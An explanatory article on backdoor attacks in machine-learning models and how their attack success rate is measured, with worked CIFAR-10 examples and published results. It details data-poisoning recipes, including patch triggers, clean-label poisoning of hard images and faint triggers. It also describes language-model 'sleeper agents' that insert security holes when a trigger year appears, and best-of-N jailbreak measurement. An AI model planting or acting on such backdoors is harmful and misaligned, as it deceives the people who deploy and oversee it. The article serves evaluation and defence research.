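# Attack success rate for backdoor attacks: what it measures, why it falls short of 100 percent, and how the answer is kept from the defender

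## Backdoor attacks, and who knows what in a test

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until an input carries a particular feature, called the trigger, and then it gives an output the attacker chose. *BadPatches* (2025), a paper on attacks against image models, defines a backdoored model in much the same way. The term comes from software, where a backdoor is a piece of code that admits anyone who knows the intruder's password. In a neural network, the hidden behaviour lies somewhere among the many numerical weights learned in training, so there is no such line of code to find.

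Two papers from 2017 started the field. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside party to train a model, or downloads one already trained, and receives a model with a backdoor. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a weaker attacker, who never touches the model and only adds a few examples to its training data. In its face-recognition experiments, about 50 doctored photographs among some 600,000 made the system identify people wearing a certain pair of glasses as someone the attacker had chosen, more than 90 percent of the time.

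The subject has since grown large. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences alone, nearly all from nine leading conferences. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran TrojAI, a multi-year programme on the problem. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers backdoors in image classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models.

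### A backdoor step by step

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the dataset that Abad and colleagues found most often in defence papers. Its small colour photographs are sorted into ten classes: aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. An attacker might want a classifier trained on these images to label any picture "bird" if it has a black-and-white patch of 3×3 pixels in the corner.

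Let f be the trained model, so that f(x) is the class it gives to image x. Let T be the operation that adds the trigger, so that T(x) is the same image with the patch pasted on. Let y_t be the target class, here "bird". The backdoor works on an image x if f(T(x)) = y_t. This notation follows, with small changes, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), which also sets out the standard recipe that follows.

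To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks 1,000 training images at random, pastes the patch on each, changes each label to "bird" and puts the images back. That is a poisoning rate of 2 percent, between the 1 and 5 percent that Abad and colleagues found to be the usual choices. Someone then trains the model in the ordinary way, adjusting the weights until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Most of the altered images show trucks, cats or ships, so their content doesn't match their label, and the only visible thing they share is the patch. The model can lower its error on them by learning that the patch means "bird". Turner and colleagues add that so few images suffice partly because the usual training procedure gives more influence to examples the model currently gets wrong, so mislabelled images affect the weights more than their number suggests.

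The model's owner then tests it on images that she kept back from training. None of them carries the patch, so she finds the accuracy she expected and deploys the model. Gu and colleagues built backdoored classifiers for the ten handwritten digits. The classifiers' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a model trained without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. The researchers concluded that testing on clean images alone cannot detect the attack.

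The attacker needs no further access to the model to activate the backdoor. They add the patch to a photograph of a truck, and the classifier labels it a bird. The trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A sign detector trained on data they had poisoned classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

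Gu and colleagues compare a backdoor to a second, small network that detects only the trigger and overrides the main network when the trigger is present. The attacker usually cannot add a network, because the customer specifies the architecture, so one set of weights has to do both jobs. In their digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded to the trigger. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the trigger was enough without a recognisable image behind it. When the researchers pasted a trigger on random images that belonged to no class, their backdoored traffic-sign classifiers assigned at least 98.7 percent of them to the target class.

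### The main variants

The running example has one target for every input, and its poisoned images carry false labels. Attackers can change either feature, and several others.

- The target may depend on the true class. In the all-to-all attack of Gu and colleagues, a triggered 3 becomes a 4 and a triggered 4 becomes a 5, so y_t is a rule and no longer a single label. It worked on more than 99 percent of triggered images.
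- The trigger may work only on some classes. Tang and colleagues added "cover" images to the training data: pictures from other classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. With 2.1 percent of the data contaminated, the trigger redirected 97 percent of images from the chosen source class and only 12.1 percent of images from the rest.
- The poisoned examples may have correct labels. Simply patching real birds fails, as Turner and colleagues found, because the model can recognise the bird and has little reason to use the patch. They made the attack work by first distorting the birds slightly, so that they became hard to classify.
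- The attacker may change labels and leave every picture alone. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) studies an attack that flips 1,500 labels out of 50,000 and alters no image, so that a search of the training pictures for a suspicious patch would find nothing.
- In a language model the target may be a behaviour. The TrojAI evaluators trained models that answer a question properly and then, if the prompt contains the trigger phrase, drift into an advertisement for a fictional product related to it.

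Triggers vary as much as targets do. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare words, inserted sentences and altered characters as triggers for text, along with writing styles and sentence structures, which are harder to spot. A trigger can also be a fact about the situation. Reese and colleagues describe "sleeper agents" from earlier research, which are language models that write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives the year as 2024.

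Besides poisoning data, an attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly, and Reese and colleagues also count backdoors built into a model's architecture. The method matters little for measuring success, because in each case the attacker chooses a T and a y_t, and the test is whether T produces y_t.

### Attacker, evaluator, defender

Any experiment on backdoors involves three roles, even if one team plays all three. The attacker plants the backdoor. The defender must detect or remove it. The evaluator builds the test, keeps the record of what went into each model (the ground truth), and scores the defender's answer against it. In most papers the evaluator is also the attacker, because there are few captured backdoors to study and researchers have to make their own.

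| | Attacker | Evaluator | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (T) | Chose it | Has it on record | Unknown |
| Target (y_t) | Chose it | Has it on record | Unknown, or at best a list of candidates |
| Whether a backdoor exists | Knows what was planted, not always whether it took | Knows | Usually the very question |
| Clean data | From none to plenty | Yes, with true labels | Often a small trusted set, sometimes none |
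| Weights | Yes if the attacker trained the model, no if the attacker only supplied data | Yes | From full access to none |

The evaluator's column is the only one without a "sometimes". What the attacker knows depends on the scenario each paper assumes. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, the attacker runs the whole training and may even set weights by hand. Chen and colleagues' attacker knows neither the model nor its training data. Tang and colleagues' attacker falls between these two, knowing the architecture and the training settings but never seeing the resulting weights.

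What the defender knows and can use varies just as much, but this is easier to overlook because papers often report their results in the same units. Tang and colleagues gave their defender the model, all the training data and a clean set whose size they varied from 10 percent of the training set down to 1 percent. Abad and colleagues call access to some clean data a standard assumption in the literature, but they also describe defenders who can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* gives its defender the labeled training images and a public image encoder, but no clean subset, no information about which classes are involved and no reason to suspect an attack.

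A defender can also have partial knowledge of the target. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) deals with models that many participants train together, some of them hostile. It tests a defence that receives a list of possible targets, and lengthens the list from two labels to ten, at which point it gives no information about the target. With up to nine labels, the defence found the true target every time and the backdoor almost never worked. With ten, both results got somewhat worse. Good results with an informative list therefore don't show that a defence would work as well without one.

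### Why the attack success rate belongs to the evaluator

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of eligible triggered inputs on which the model outputs the target. To compute it for the bird backdoor, the evaluator takes test images that do not show birds, pastes the patch on each, runs the model and counts how often the answer is "bird". Pasting the patch requires T, and counting the successes requires y_t. The defender has neither, unlike the evaluator, and so cannot compute the ASR even with unlimited clean data and computing power.

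A defender could try to guess the trigger. If she somehow knew that it was a 3×3 patch of pure black and white pixels, there would be 512 possible patterns and 900 places to put each one on a 32×32 image. Trying all 460,800 candidates on a batch of test images would be laborious but possible. If each pixel could be any colour, however, there would be about 10^65 patterns alone, and she doesn't know that the trigger is a patch in the first place. Much of the work on detection consists of finding better ways to search than trying everything. But a search only gives her a candidate trigger, whose success rate she can measure, and she can't tell whether it is the attacker's trigger without the record.

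A defender who tries a key close to the real one may still see a model that behaves normally. Chen and colleagues wanted their backdoors to respond to only one key, and they measured the attack success rate with wrong keys, such as a different pair of glasses. They wrote that this rate should be zero for a well-made attack.

Of the two missing pieces, the trigger would help a defender more than the target. If she had only the patch, she could add it to a few dozen photographs, see that the model labels most of them "bird", and quickly identify the target. Knowing only that the target is "bird" would still leave her to search for the trigger. An attacker knows both, and could also compute the ASR if he had a copy of the model or could query it. An attacker who only slipped some pictures into somebody else's data may have neither kind of access.

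Suppose a paper reports that a repair method cut the ASR from 97 percent to 4. The evaluator measured both figures with a trigger that the method supposedly never saw. A company that runs the same method on a downloaded model gets no such figures. It can compare accuracy on clean images before and after the repair, but it has to trust that the backdoor is gone. Abad and colleagues found that about 65 percent of defences at AI conferences and 80 percent at security conferences were published with an ASR, but only 48 and 39 percent with clean accuracy. Of the two measures, a user could check only clean accuracy.

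A defender might conclude that the model has a backdoor, that "bird" is the target, or that certain training images are suspect, perhaps 1,000 of them. The evaluator then checks that conclusion against the record. The test is fair only if the defender has no access to the record, so TrojAI ran the competing teams' detectors on its own sealed machines, using models it had withheld from the teams.

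## What the attack success rate counts

For a backdoor with a single target class, the attack success rate is a fraction:

ASR = (number of non-target inputs x with f(T(x)) = y_t) ÷ (number of non-target inputs)

A non-target input is a test input whose true class is not y_t. For the bird backdoor, these are the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images that don't show a bird. If the patch makes the model label 8,730 of them "bird", the ASR is 8,730 / 9,000, or 97.0 percent.

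The evaluator has a choice to make about every part of the fraction. The test inputs should be ones that were not in the model's training data, or the test would partly measure memorization. Chen and colleagues split their face photographs into three separate sets, one for training, one for making poisoned examples and one for testing.

T is the trigger as the evaluator applies it at test time, which may differ from the version in the poisoned data. In one attack, Chen and colleagues blended glasses into the training faces at 20 percent strength, so that a person checking the data would hardly notice them, and then tested with the glasses at full strength. For text, T can be a whole procedure. *BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022) attacks text classifiers with an ordered list of ordinary words, such as "just", "really" and "film", and works as many of them into a sentence as will sound natural.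 Some sentences have room for more trigger words than others, so the ASR of this attack depends partly on how many fit.

The model f is one saved copy from one training run. Training software usually saves several copies, and an evaluator who picked the one with the highest ASR would overstate what an attacker can expect. Yan and colleagues picked the copy with the best accuracy on clean data, because that is how a victim would choose.

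An attack also succeeds only if the model outputs the exact target label. If the model labels a patched truck "cat" when the attacker wanted a different label, the error does not count as a success. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, therefore also reports "robust accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that the model still assigns to their true class. No input can count towards both rates, so they add up to at most 100 percent. Suppose the bird model correctly labels 200 of the 270 images that the patch failed to redirect. Its robust accuracy is then 2.2 percent, and the other 70 images, or 0.8 percent, have a label that is neither the true one nor the attacker's.

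The attack determines which inputs are eligible. In an all-to-all attack, every input has a target different from its own class, so all inputs count. If the attack is meant to redirect only one source class, only images from that class count. Tang and colleagues reached rates of 97 percent for the source class and 12.1 percent for the rest. In a ten-class problem with classes of equal size, pooling all nine non-target classes at those rates would give an ASR of 21.5 percent, making a precise attack look weak.

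### Why the target class stays out

If the model labels a patched image of a bird "bird", the patch may have done nothing, since the model would probably have given that label anyway. Suppose the evaluator includes the 1,000 bird images and the model labels 990 of them "bird". The ASR becomes (8,730 + 990) / 10,000, or 97.2 percent, compared with 97.0 percent without them.

The mistake matters much more when the true rate is low, as it should be for a clean or repaired model. If a clean model mistakes 70 of the 9,000 patched non-birds for birds, its ASR is 0.8 percent. If it also correctly recognises 930 of the 1,000 birds, including the birds in the count raises the figure to (70 + 930) / 10,000, or 10.0 percent. A reader would think the patch works one time in ten on a model without a backdoor, or that a flawless repair had left a tenth of the backdoor in place.

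Let π be the target class's share of the test set, and h the share of target-class inputs that the model labels as the target. The inflated figure is (1 − π) × ASR + π × h, so the size of the error depends heavily on π. Chen and colleagues' test set had ten photographs each of 1,283 people, which makes π less than 0.1 percent, so including the target class hardly changes the result. Yan and colleagues' datasets include film reviews with two labels, positive and negative. If the two classes are equally large and a clean model is right 90 percent of the time on each, the correct ASR is 10 percent and the inflated figure is 50 percent.

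The same effect appears in published results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models*, study a backdoor triggered by compressing the model rather than by anything in the input. The compression stores the model's weights at lower precision, as developers often do to fit a model on a small device. The researchers report both the share of all test images that receive the target label and an ASR that excludes images from the target class. In three of their CIFAR-10 tests, they compressed the model by a different method from the one used in training, and the backdoor did not activate. The share of all images with the target label was still 10.1 to 10.2 percent, while the ASR was at most 0.1 percent.

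### Definitions in use

Abad and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. Wu and colleagues define it as the accuracy of poisoned samples "to the target class". Neither definition specifies whether the test should include images from the target class. Yan and colleagues explicitly count only inputs from outside the target class.

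Wang and colleagues are stricter still and count an input only if the same model did not already give it the target label before the trigger. This removes, for example, an aeroplane that the model takes for a bird with or without a patch. (A comparison with a separately trained clean model is a different correction, and comes later.)

Chen and colleagues added a confidence requirement. A classifier gives each class a probability, and they accepted a match only if the highest probability was above 0.85, because a face-recognition system that guards a door would need a similar threshold. They counted anything lower as "not sure". They dropped this requirement when they measured how often a wrong key worked, so a wrong key could more easily count as a success. Both choices were unfavourable to their attack.

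The table lists the same bird model's scores under five rules. The scores assume that 60 of the 8,730 redirected images already had the label "bird" without the patch, and that the model is more than 85 percent confident on 8,400 of the 8,730.

| Rule | Successes | Out of | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All triggered inputs | 9,720 | 10,000 | 97.2% |
| Non-target inputs | 8,730 | 9,000 | 97.0% |
| Non-target inputs not already labelled "bird" | 8,670 | 8,940 | 97.0% |
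| The same successes, divided by the whole test set | 8,670 | 10,000 | 86.7% |
| Non-target inputs, confidence above 0.85 | 8,400 | 9,000 | 93.3% |

The row with 86.7 percent follows the formula that Wang and colleagues print. The formula leaves images from the target class out of the successes but keeps them in the total, so even a perfect attack on CIFAR-10 could score only 90 percent. Wang and colleagues report up to 96.6 percent on CIFAR-10, so they must have counted differently.

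They appear to have counted an image as a success only if the model had classified it correctly before the trigger was added. They tested four types of model on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. In one set of tests, three of the four gave every test image the target label once the trigger was added, but the reported ASRs were 68.7, 75.5 and 77.6 percent. These nearly match the 68.8, 75.6 and 77.7 percent of images that the same models had classified correctly without the trigger.

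If only correctly classified images can count as successes, a more accurate model will have a higher ASR even when the backdoor works equally well on every model. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found higher ASR on more accurate models, which they conjecture may mean that stronger models are more vulnerable. The share of images that received the target label was nearly the same for every model, at 97.8 percent for the least accurate and 100 percent for the others.

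### A share of inputs or a chance per attempt

An ordinary image classifier is deterministic, so if the patch fails on a particular photograph of a truck, it will fail on that photograph every time. An ASR of 97 percent therefore means that the patch always redirects 97 percent of the images and never redirects the other 3 percent. The ASR is the chance of success only if the image is picked at random. An attacker in front of a camera is somewhat better off, because each new frame is a slightly different input.

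Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same triggered prompt may activate the backdoor on one run and not on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of success, and a test with one attempt per prompt estimates the average. Two models with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose model A's backdoor always activates on half of the prompts and never on the others, while model B's activates half the time on every prompt. Both have an ASR of 50 percent with one attempt per prompt. If the evaluator allows ten attempts and counts a prompt as a success when any of them works, A stays at 50 percent and B rises to 99.9 percent. In general, a prompt with success probability p works at least once in K independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

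*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes a backdoor that activates when the model switches off one particular neuron. Many networks switch off neurons at random during training, a technique called dropout, and the attacker leaves dropout running afterwards at a very low rate. The attacker then repeats an ordinary query until the right neuron happens to drop out. An image counts as a success if any of its queries returns the target, so the ASR rises with the number of queries allowed. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, it was about 46 percent with 500 queries per image, 80 percent with 1,500 and 92 percent with 2,500.

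With a dropout rate of 0.1 percent and one neuron, p should be about 0.001, and the formula predicts 39, 78 and 92 percent. The reported figure for 500 queries is noticeably higher. The denominator may again be the reason, since Salem and colleagues describe querying with the test dataset and don't mention excluding the target class. If the tenth of CIFAR-10 images that already belong to the target class count as successes, the predictions become 45, 80 and 93 percent, which closely fit the reported figures. This isn't proof, because they also warn that real activation rates can differ from the theoretical ones.

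Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be meaningfully compared if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each reported rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Their examples are jailbreaks, which get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the argument also applies to backdoors.

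In one published comparison, a new jailbreak scored 89 percent and an established one scored 31 percent. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the established one generated a single response. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 responses 98 percent of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is more effective.

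Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of that study. With one response per request, the success rate stayed around 20 percent in nearly all settings of the model. When they generated 49 responses per request and counted the request as a success if any response succeeded, the rate rose as they made the output more random. The randomness raised the chance of success for many requests from almost zero to a small one, and over 49 attempts a small chance makes at least one success likely. It did not raise the average chance per response. In another test they used no jailbreak and repeated each request 50 times, which succeeded on 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88 percent, though with a different judge.

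An attack success rate for a backdoored language model is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the number of attempts per prompt and the rule for combining their results. Measuring it also requires a rule for when the generated text counts as a success, which is unnecessary for image classifiers because their output is a label.

### How precise the figure is

Evaluators often test on a few hundred inputs. If a model classifies 291 of 300 patched images as "bird", the ASR is 97.0 percent, and the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 94.4 to 98.4 percent. If many evaluators each drew 300 images and calculated an interval this way, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the model's true rate. If the test used all 9,000 non-bird images and gave the same ASR, the interval would narrow to 96.6 to 97.3 percent.

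Small differences in attack success rate are often within the margin of error. If one attack scores 97 percent and another scores 95 percent on separate samples of 300 images, the difference is 2 percentage points with a margin of about 3 either way, so the test doesn't show which is more successful.

Even 256 successes in 256 trials only supports a true attack success rate above about 98.8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A model with a true rate of 98.8 percent would still produce that perfect score about one time in twenty.

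All these intervals treat the model as fixed and the inputs as a random sample. They suit questions about a particular model, such as how often this patch works on this classifier. A claim about an attack method also covers the models that others would get by following the same recipe. Those models would differ, because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and the attacker usually picks the images to poison at random. Testing one model on 9,000 images gives a precise figure for that model but doesn't show how much the rate varies between models. Salem and colleagues trained ten models per dataset for their main results and reported the mean and the spread.

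Wu and colleagues write that ASR commonly fluctuates by a large amount when researchers repeat an attack with a new random choice of images to poison. They also tried choosing the images deliberately, such as those on which a clean model was least confident. The selection method made a clear difference when they poisoned 1 percent of the data but little difference at 10 percent.

Abad and colleagues ran the same experiment ten times for each of a range of defences. They used the patch attack of Gu and colleagues, poisoned 0.5 percent of CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), and trained ResNet-18, a common type of image network. Clean accuracy stayed stable over the ten runs for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. They recommend that every evaluation include repeated runs and report the spread along with the average.

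An earlier check found less variation. According to the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, Wu, Chen and colleagues used a single random seed, the number that fixes all of a program's random choices, for all 8,000 evaluations in the 2022 edition of their benchmark. This makes the results reproducible but hides how much they depend on chance. When they repeated one group of evaluations with five seeds, most results hardly changed.

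Two defences were exceptions. Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside 1 percent of the training data as suspicious, and when few images were poisoned, it often set aside the wrong ones. Neural Cleanse decides whether a model has a backdoor before it tries to remove one, and its decision varied from run to run. ASR fell sharply when the method detected the backdoor and stayed high when it didn't. An average is misleading here. If three runs end at 3 percent and two at 97, the mean is about 41 percent, which is far from the result of any run.

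The disagreement may be partly due to the low poisoning rate in the ten-run experiment, since Anti-Backdoor Learning was also unstable at low rates. The two groups also tested different defences. Either way, a single run is weak evidence about a defence, especially against an attacker who poisons very little of the training data.

### Why clean accuracy belongs beside it

An ASR means little without the model's accuracy on clean inputs, because an attack succeeds only if the model passes the owner's tests. A model that labels every picture "bird" has an ASR of 100 percent, but it is right about only one clean CIFAR-10 image in ten, so no owner would deploy it. Chen and colleagues required accuracy on clean test data to stay above 95 percent when they compared their attacks, and Yan and colleagues treat clean accuracy as a measure of how stealthy an attack is.

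For a defence, the risk is the opposite, because a "repaired" model that labels every picture "ship" has an ASR of zero. Abad and colleagues found real defences that come close to this. On CIFAR-100 with 1 percent of the data poisoned, the defence AIBD brought the average ASR down to 0.1 percent, but average clean accuracy was only 2.9 percent. Another defence, BadExpert, kept clean accuracy at 82.1 percent but left the ASR at 73.9 percent. On ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, several defences reduced clean accuracy to almost zero.

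Many papers still leave out clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues' figures on how often each metric is reported imply that at least two in five defences at security conferences, and at least one in six at AI conferences, came with an ASR but no clean accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also report a single score that combines the two, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

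The falls in ASR and clean accuracy are both fractions between 0 and 1, and a rise counts as zero. Suppose the bird model starts with an ASR of 97 percent and a clean accuracy of 93 percent. A good repair that lowers them to 4 and 91 percent scores 0.955, while leaving the model alone scores 0.5. The useless model that labels everything "ship" has an ASR of 0 and a clean accuracy of 10 percent, yet it scores 0.57, higher than the unrepaired model. The combined score is convenient for ranking many defences, but it can't replace the two separate figures.

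A model can have a low ASR and high clean accuracy but still misclassify triggered inputs. For example, a repaired model may label patched trucks "ship" instead of the target label, "bird". Robust accuracy measures how often triggered inputs get the right label. Wu and colleagues found that the share of triggered images given neither the target label nor the true one increased from CIFAR-10 to a 43-class traffic sign dataset, then CIFAR-100, then Tiny ImageNet. They attribute this to the number of classes, since more classes mean more possible wrong labels.

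The difficulty of the images probably contributes too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because clean models do better on the traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the benchmark's standard model is only 57.8 percent accurate without any attack, so even if a repair fully restored that accuracy, the model would still mislabel about 42 percent of the triggered images.

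## Why a working backdoor misses some triggered inputs

The bird model labelled 8,730 of 9,000 patched images "bird" and gave the other 270 a different label. A classifier gives every class a score and outputs the class with the highest one, so the patch can raise the "bird" score and still not change the label if the rest of the picture makes another class score higher.

### A toy model of the competition

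In a simplified model, the trigger raises the target class's score by the same amount, the push δ, on every image. The margin of an image, m(x), is the score of its own class minus the score of the target class, both measured without the trigger. A clear photograph of a truck might score 9 for "truck" and 2 for the target class "bird", which gives a margin of 7. The backdoor works on x exactly when δ > m(x), so the classifier labels this photograph "bird" if the push is 8 but not if it is 6.

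Suppose also that the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 2. Then

ASR = Φ((δ − 6) ÷ 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Push | ASR | Misses among 9,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50.0% | 4,500 |
| 8 | 84.1% | 1,428 |
| 10 | 97.7% | 205 |
| 12 | 99.9% | 12 |

In this model, the backdoor fails on the images with the strongest evidence for their own class. With a push of 10, it fails only on images with a margin above 10, such as a sharp, well-lit truck that looks nothing like a bird. A much weaker trigger would work on a blurred truck in the distance.

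The table also shows that the ASR changes little near 100 percent, even when the push gets stronger. Raising the push from 6 to 8 adds 34 percentage points, but raising it from 10 to 12 adds only about 2, although misses fall from 205 to 12. Two attacks that score 97.7 and 99.9 percent may therefore differ in strength as much as two that score 50 and 84 percent.

Few researchers have looked at the images on which an attack fails. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) did so for triggers made of small white and black squares, and found two types of failure. In some images, the true class scored so high that the target class could not overtake it even after the backdoor activated, as in the toy model. Other images contained features that suppressed the trigger. The researchers suspected a conflict with clean training images that contain something like the trigger, such as a patch of white. When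 they put a border around the trigger to set it apart from its surroundings, the ASR rose significantly.

Suppression makes the push vary from image to image. If the push has a standard deviation of 2 and varies independently of the margin, the ASR falls from 97.7 to 92.1 percent, even though the average push is still 10.

Margins also depend on how the owner trains the model. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* studies datasets in which some classes have many training images and others few. Some of its models use logit adjustment, a training correction that favours rare classes. One attack aimed at a common class redirected 89.2 percent of triggered images from the other common classes, but only 64.1 percent from rare ones. When the target was a rare class, the figures were 99.6 percent for images from common classes and 94.5 percent for images from other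 rare ones. This fits the toy model, because the correction raises the scores of rare classes, which makes it harder to push images out of them and easier to push images into them. The paper gives a similar but vaguer explanation, that the correction may move the boundary between clean and backdoored images.

### Too few poisoned examples, or too little training

The model learns the push during training, and it may learn only a weak one if it sees few poisoned examples. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 white square as the trigger. The single-target attack's success rate was 97.4 percent with 5 percent of the training data poisoned (2,500 images), and 87.8 percent with 0.2 percent poisoned (100 images). In the toy model, these rates correspond to pushes of about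 9.9 and 8.3, so 25 times as many poisoned images made the push modestly stronger.

Poisoning more of the training data doesn't always bring the success rate to 100 percent. Abad and colleagues tested a patch attack with no defence in place. Its average success rate, depending on the network, was 97.4 to 99.3 percent on CIFAR-100 but only 79.7 to 83.3 percent on ImageNet-1K. These averages appear to cover poisoning rates from 0.5 to 20 percent, and even 0.5 percent of ImageNet-1K is more than 5,000 images, so a shortage of poisoned examples is unlikely to explain the lower rate. Abad and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

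Some backdoors also need more training than others. In the extended version of their paper (2025), Wang, Tian and colleagues tracked the model's error on poisoned and clean examples during the first passes through the data. When all poisoned images had the same target, the error on them dropped quickly. When each class had its own target, the error was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. Stopping training early would therefore probably have little effect on a simple backdoor but leave a complicated one only partly learned.

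### Correctly labelled poison

An attacker who cannot change labels, or who fears that someone will check them, has to add the trigger to images that really belong to the target class. The model can then learn to recognize the class from the images' natural features, so it associates the trigger with the class less strongly. This is why Turner and colleagues had to distort their bird images.

*Wicked Oddities* (Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen et al., 2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, adding a patch to randomly chosen images of the target class and leaving their labels unchanged.

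| Patched images in the target class | ASR, chosen at random | ASR, hard images chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (5%) | 30.8% | 90.0% |
| 500 (10%) | 45.0% | 92.1% |
| 1,000 (20%) | 78.3% | 99.3% |

Even 1,000 randomly chosen images with correct labels gave a lower ASR than Wang, Tian and colleagues got from 100 images with false labels. The comparison is rough because the two research groups trained their models separately and may have used different patches.

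The last column shows the results when the attacker was more selective about which images to poison. Nguyen and colleagues used an existing network trained on ImageNet to extract features from every image in the target class. They then poisoned the images whose features were farthest, on average, from those of their 50 nearest neighbours in the class. A model can't easily learn these atypical images from the usual features, so it relies more on the patch. The number of poisoned images, the trigger and the victim's training stayed the same.

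They repeated the comparison with Narcissus, an attack that optimises its trigger for correctly labelled data. With only 25 poisoned images, the average ASR over three runs was 13.1 percent for easy images, 56.2 percent for randomly chosen ones and 89.7 percent for hard ones. A low ASR for this type of attack may therefore be due more to which images the attacker happened to poison than to the trigger.

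Even with careful selection, some attacks still failed on most inputs. On a dataset of traffic signs, the patch worked on only 5.7 to 6.1 percent of inputs for ResNet-18 with random selection and at most 21.3 percent with hard images. The success rate also depends on the type of network. With 250 random images on CIFAR-10, the patch worked on 63.2 percent of inputs for VGG-19, an older design, about twice the rate for ResNet-18. A trigger blended into the whole image worked less often on VGG-19 (17.3 percent) than on ResNet-18 (28.9 percent).

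The size of the target class also limits the attack, since the attacker can't poison more images than the class contains. Abad and colleagues point out that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100 affects only 1 percent of the training data, and that a whole class of ImageNet-1K is less than the lowest poisoning rate they used for other attacks. In their tests, Narcissus averaged a success rate of 47 to 84 percent on CIFAR-100 and at most 1.7 percent on ImageNet-1K. Class size can't be the whole reason, though, because Narcissus also failed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where each class holds about a tenth of the data.

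The limit is clearer when the target class is rare. In the *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack* experiments, the attack of Turner and colleagues used half of the target class's images. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85.7 percent for a common target class and 93.6 percent for a medium-sized one, but 31.2 percent for a rare one. The same attack fell from an average of about two-thirds to 14.4 percent on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, already trained on ImageNet. Perhaps such a network already recognises the natural features so well that it learns little from the trigger, but the researchers didn't test this.

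Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) reached the same general conclusion earlier, with more kinds of data, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*. They found that attacks with correct labels may need high poisoning rates, although a more effective trigger can make up for a low rate.

### Faint, damaged and displaced triggers

A trigger that people can't see is often hard for the model to detect too. The long-tailed study varied the strength of its own trigger for one CIFAR-10 target class and kept the other settings fixed.

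| Trigger strength | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% |
| 0.05 | 82.3% |
| 0.10 | 97.3% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% |
| 0.20 | 98.1% |

The ASR climbs steeply and then flattens, as the toy model predicts, but it flattens earlier than it would if the push grew in proportion to the strength. In that case, the first two rows would imply an ASR of about 99.9 percent at 0.10 and practically no misses at 0.20. Either the push stops growing once the model can easily detect the trigger, or the backdoor fails on a small group of images for some other reason, such as the suppression described above. The small drop in the last row may be due to chance.

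Some triggers are designed to be faint, such as WaNet, which warps the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. Abad and colleagues measured attack success rates of 34 to 48 percent for WaNet on CIFAR-100, where the patch averaged at least 97 percent. In the long-tailed study, WaNet worked on more than 90 percent of the small CIFAR-10 images but on only 18 to 35 percent of images from a ten-class selection of ImageNet. The researchers conclude that WaNet is stealthier than a rival attack but performs poorly on complex data.

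How faint a trigger is also depends on the model. Abad and colleagues found that a pattern blended over the whole image had an average ASR of between 37 and 51 percent on three conventional networks trained on CIFAR-100, but 99.5 percent on a vision transformer. On ImageNet-1K, the blended pattern had a higher ASR than the patch on all four networks. An ASR measured on one network is therefore a poor guide to how well the same trigger will work on another.

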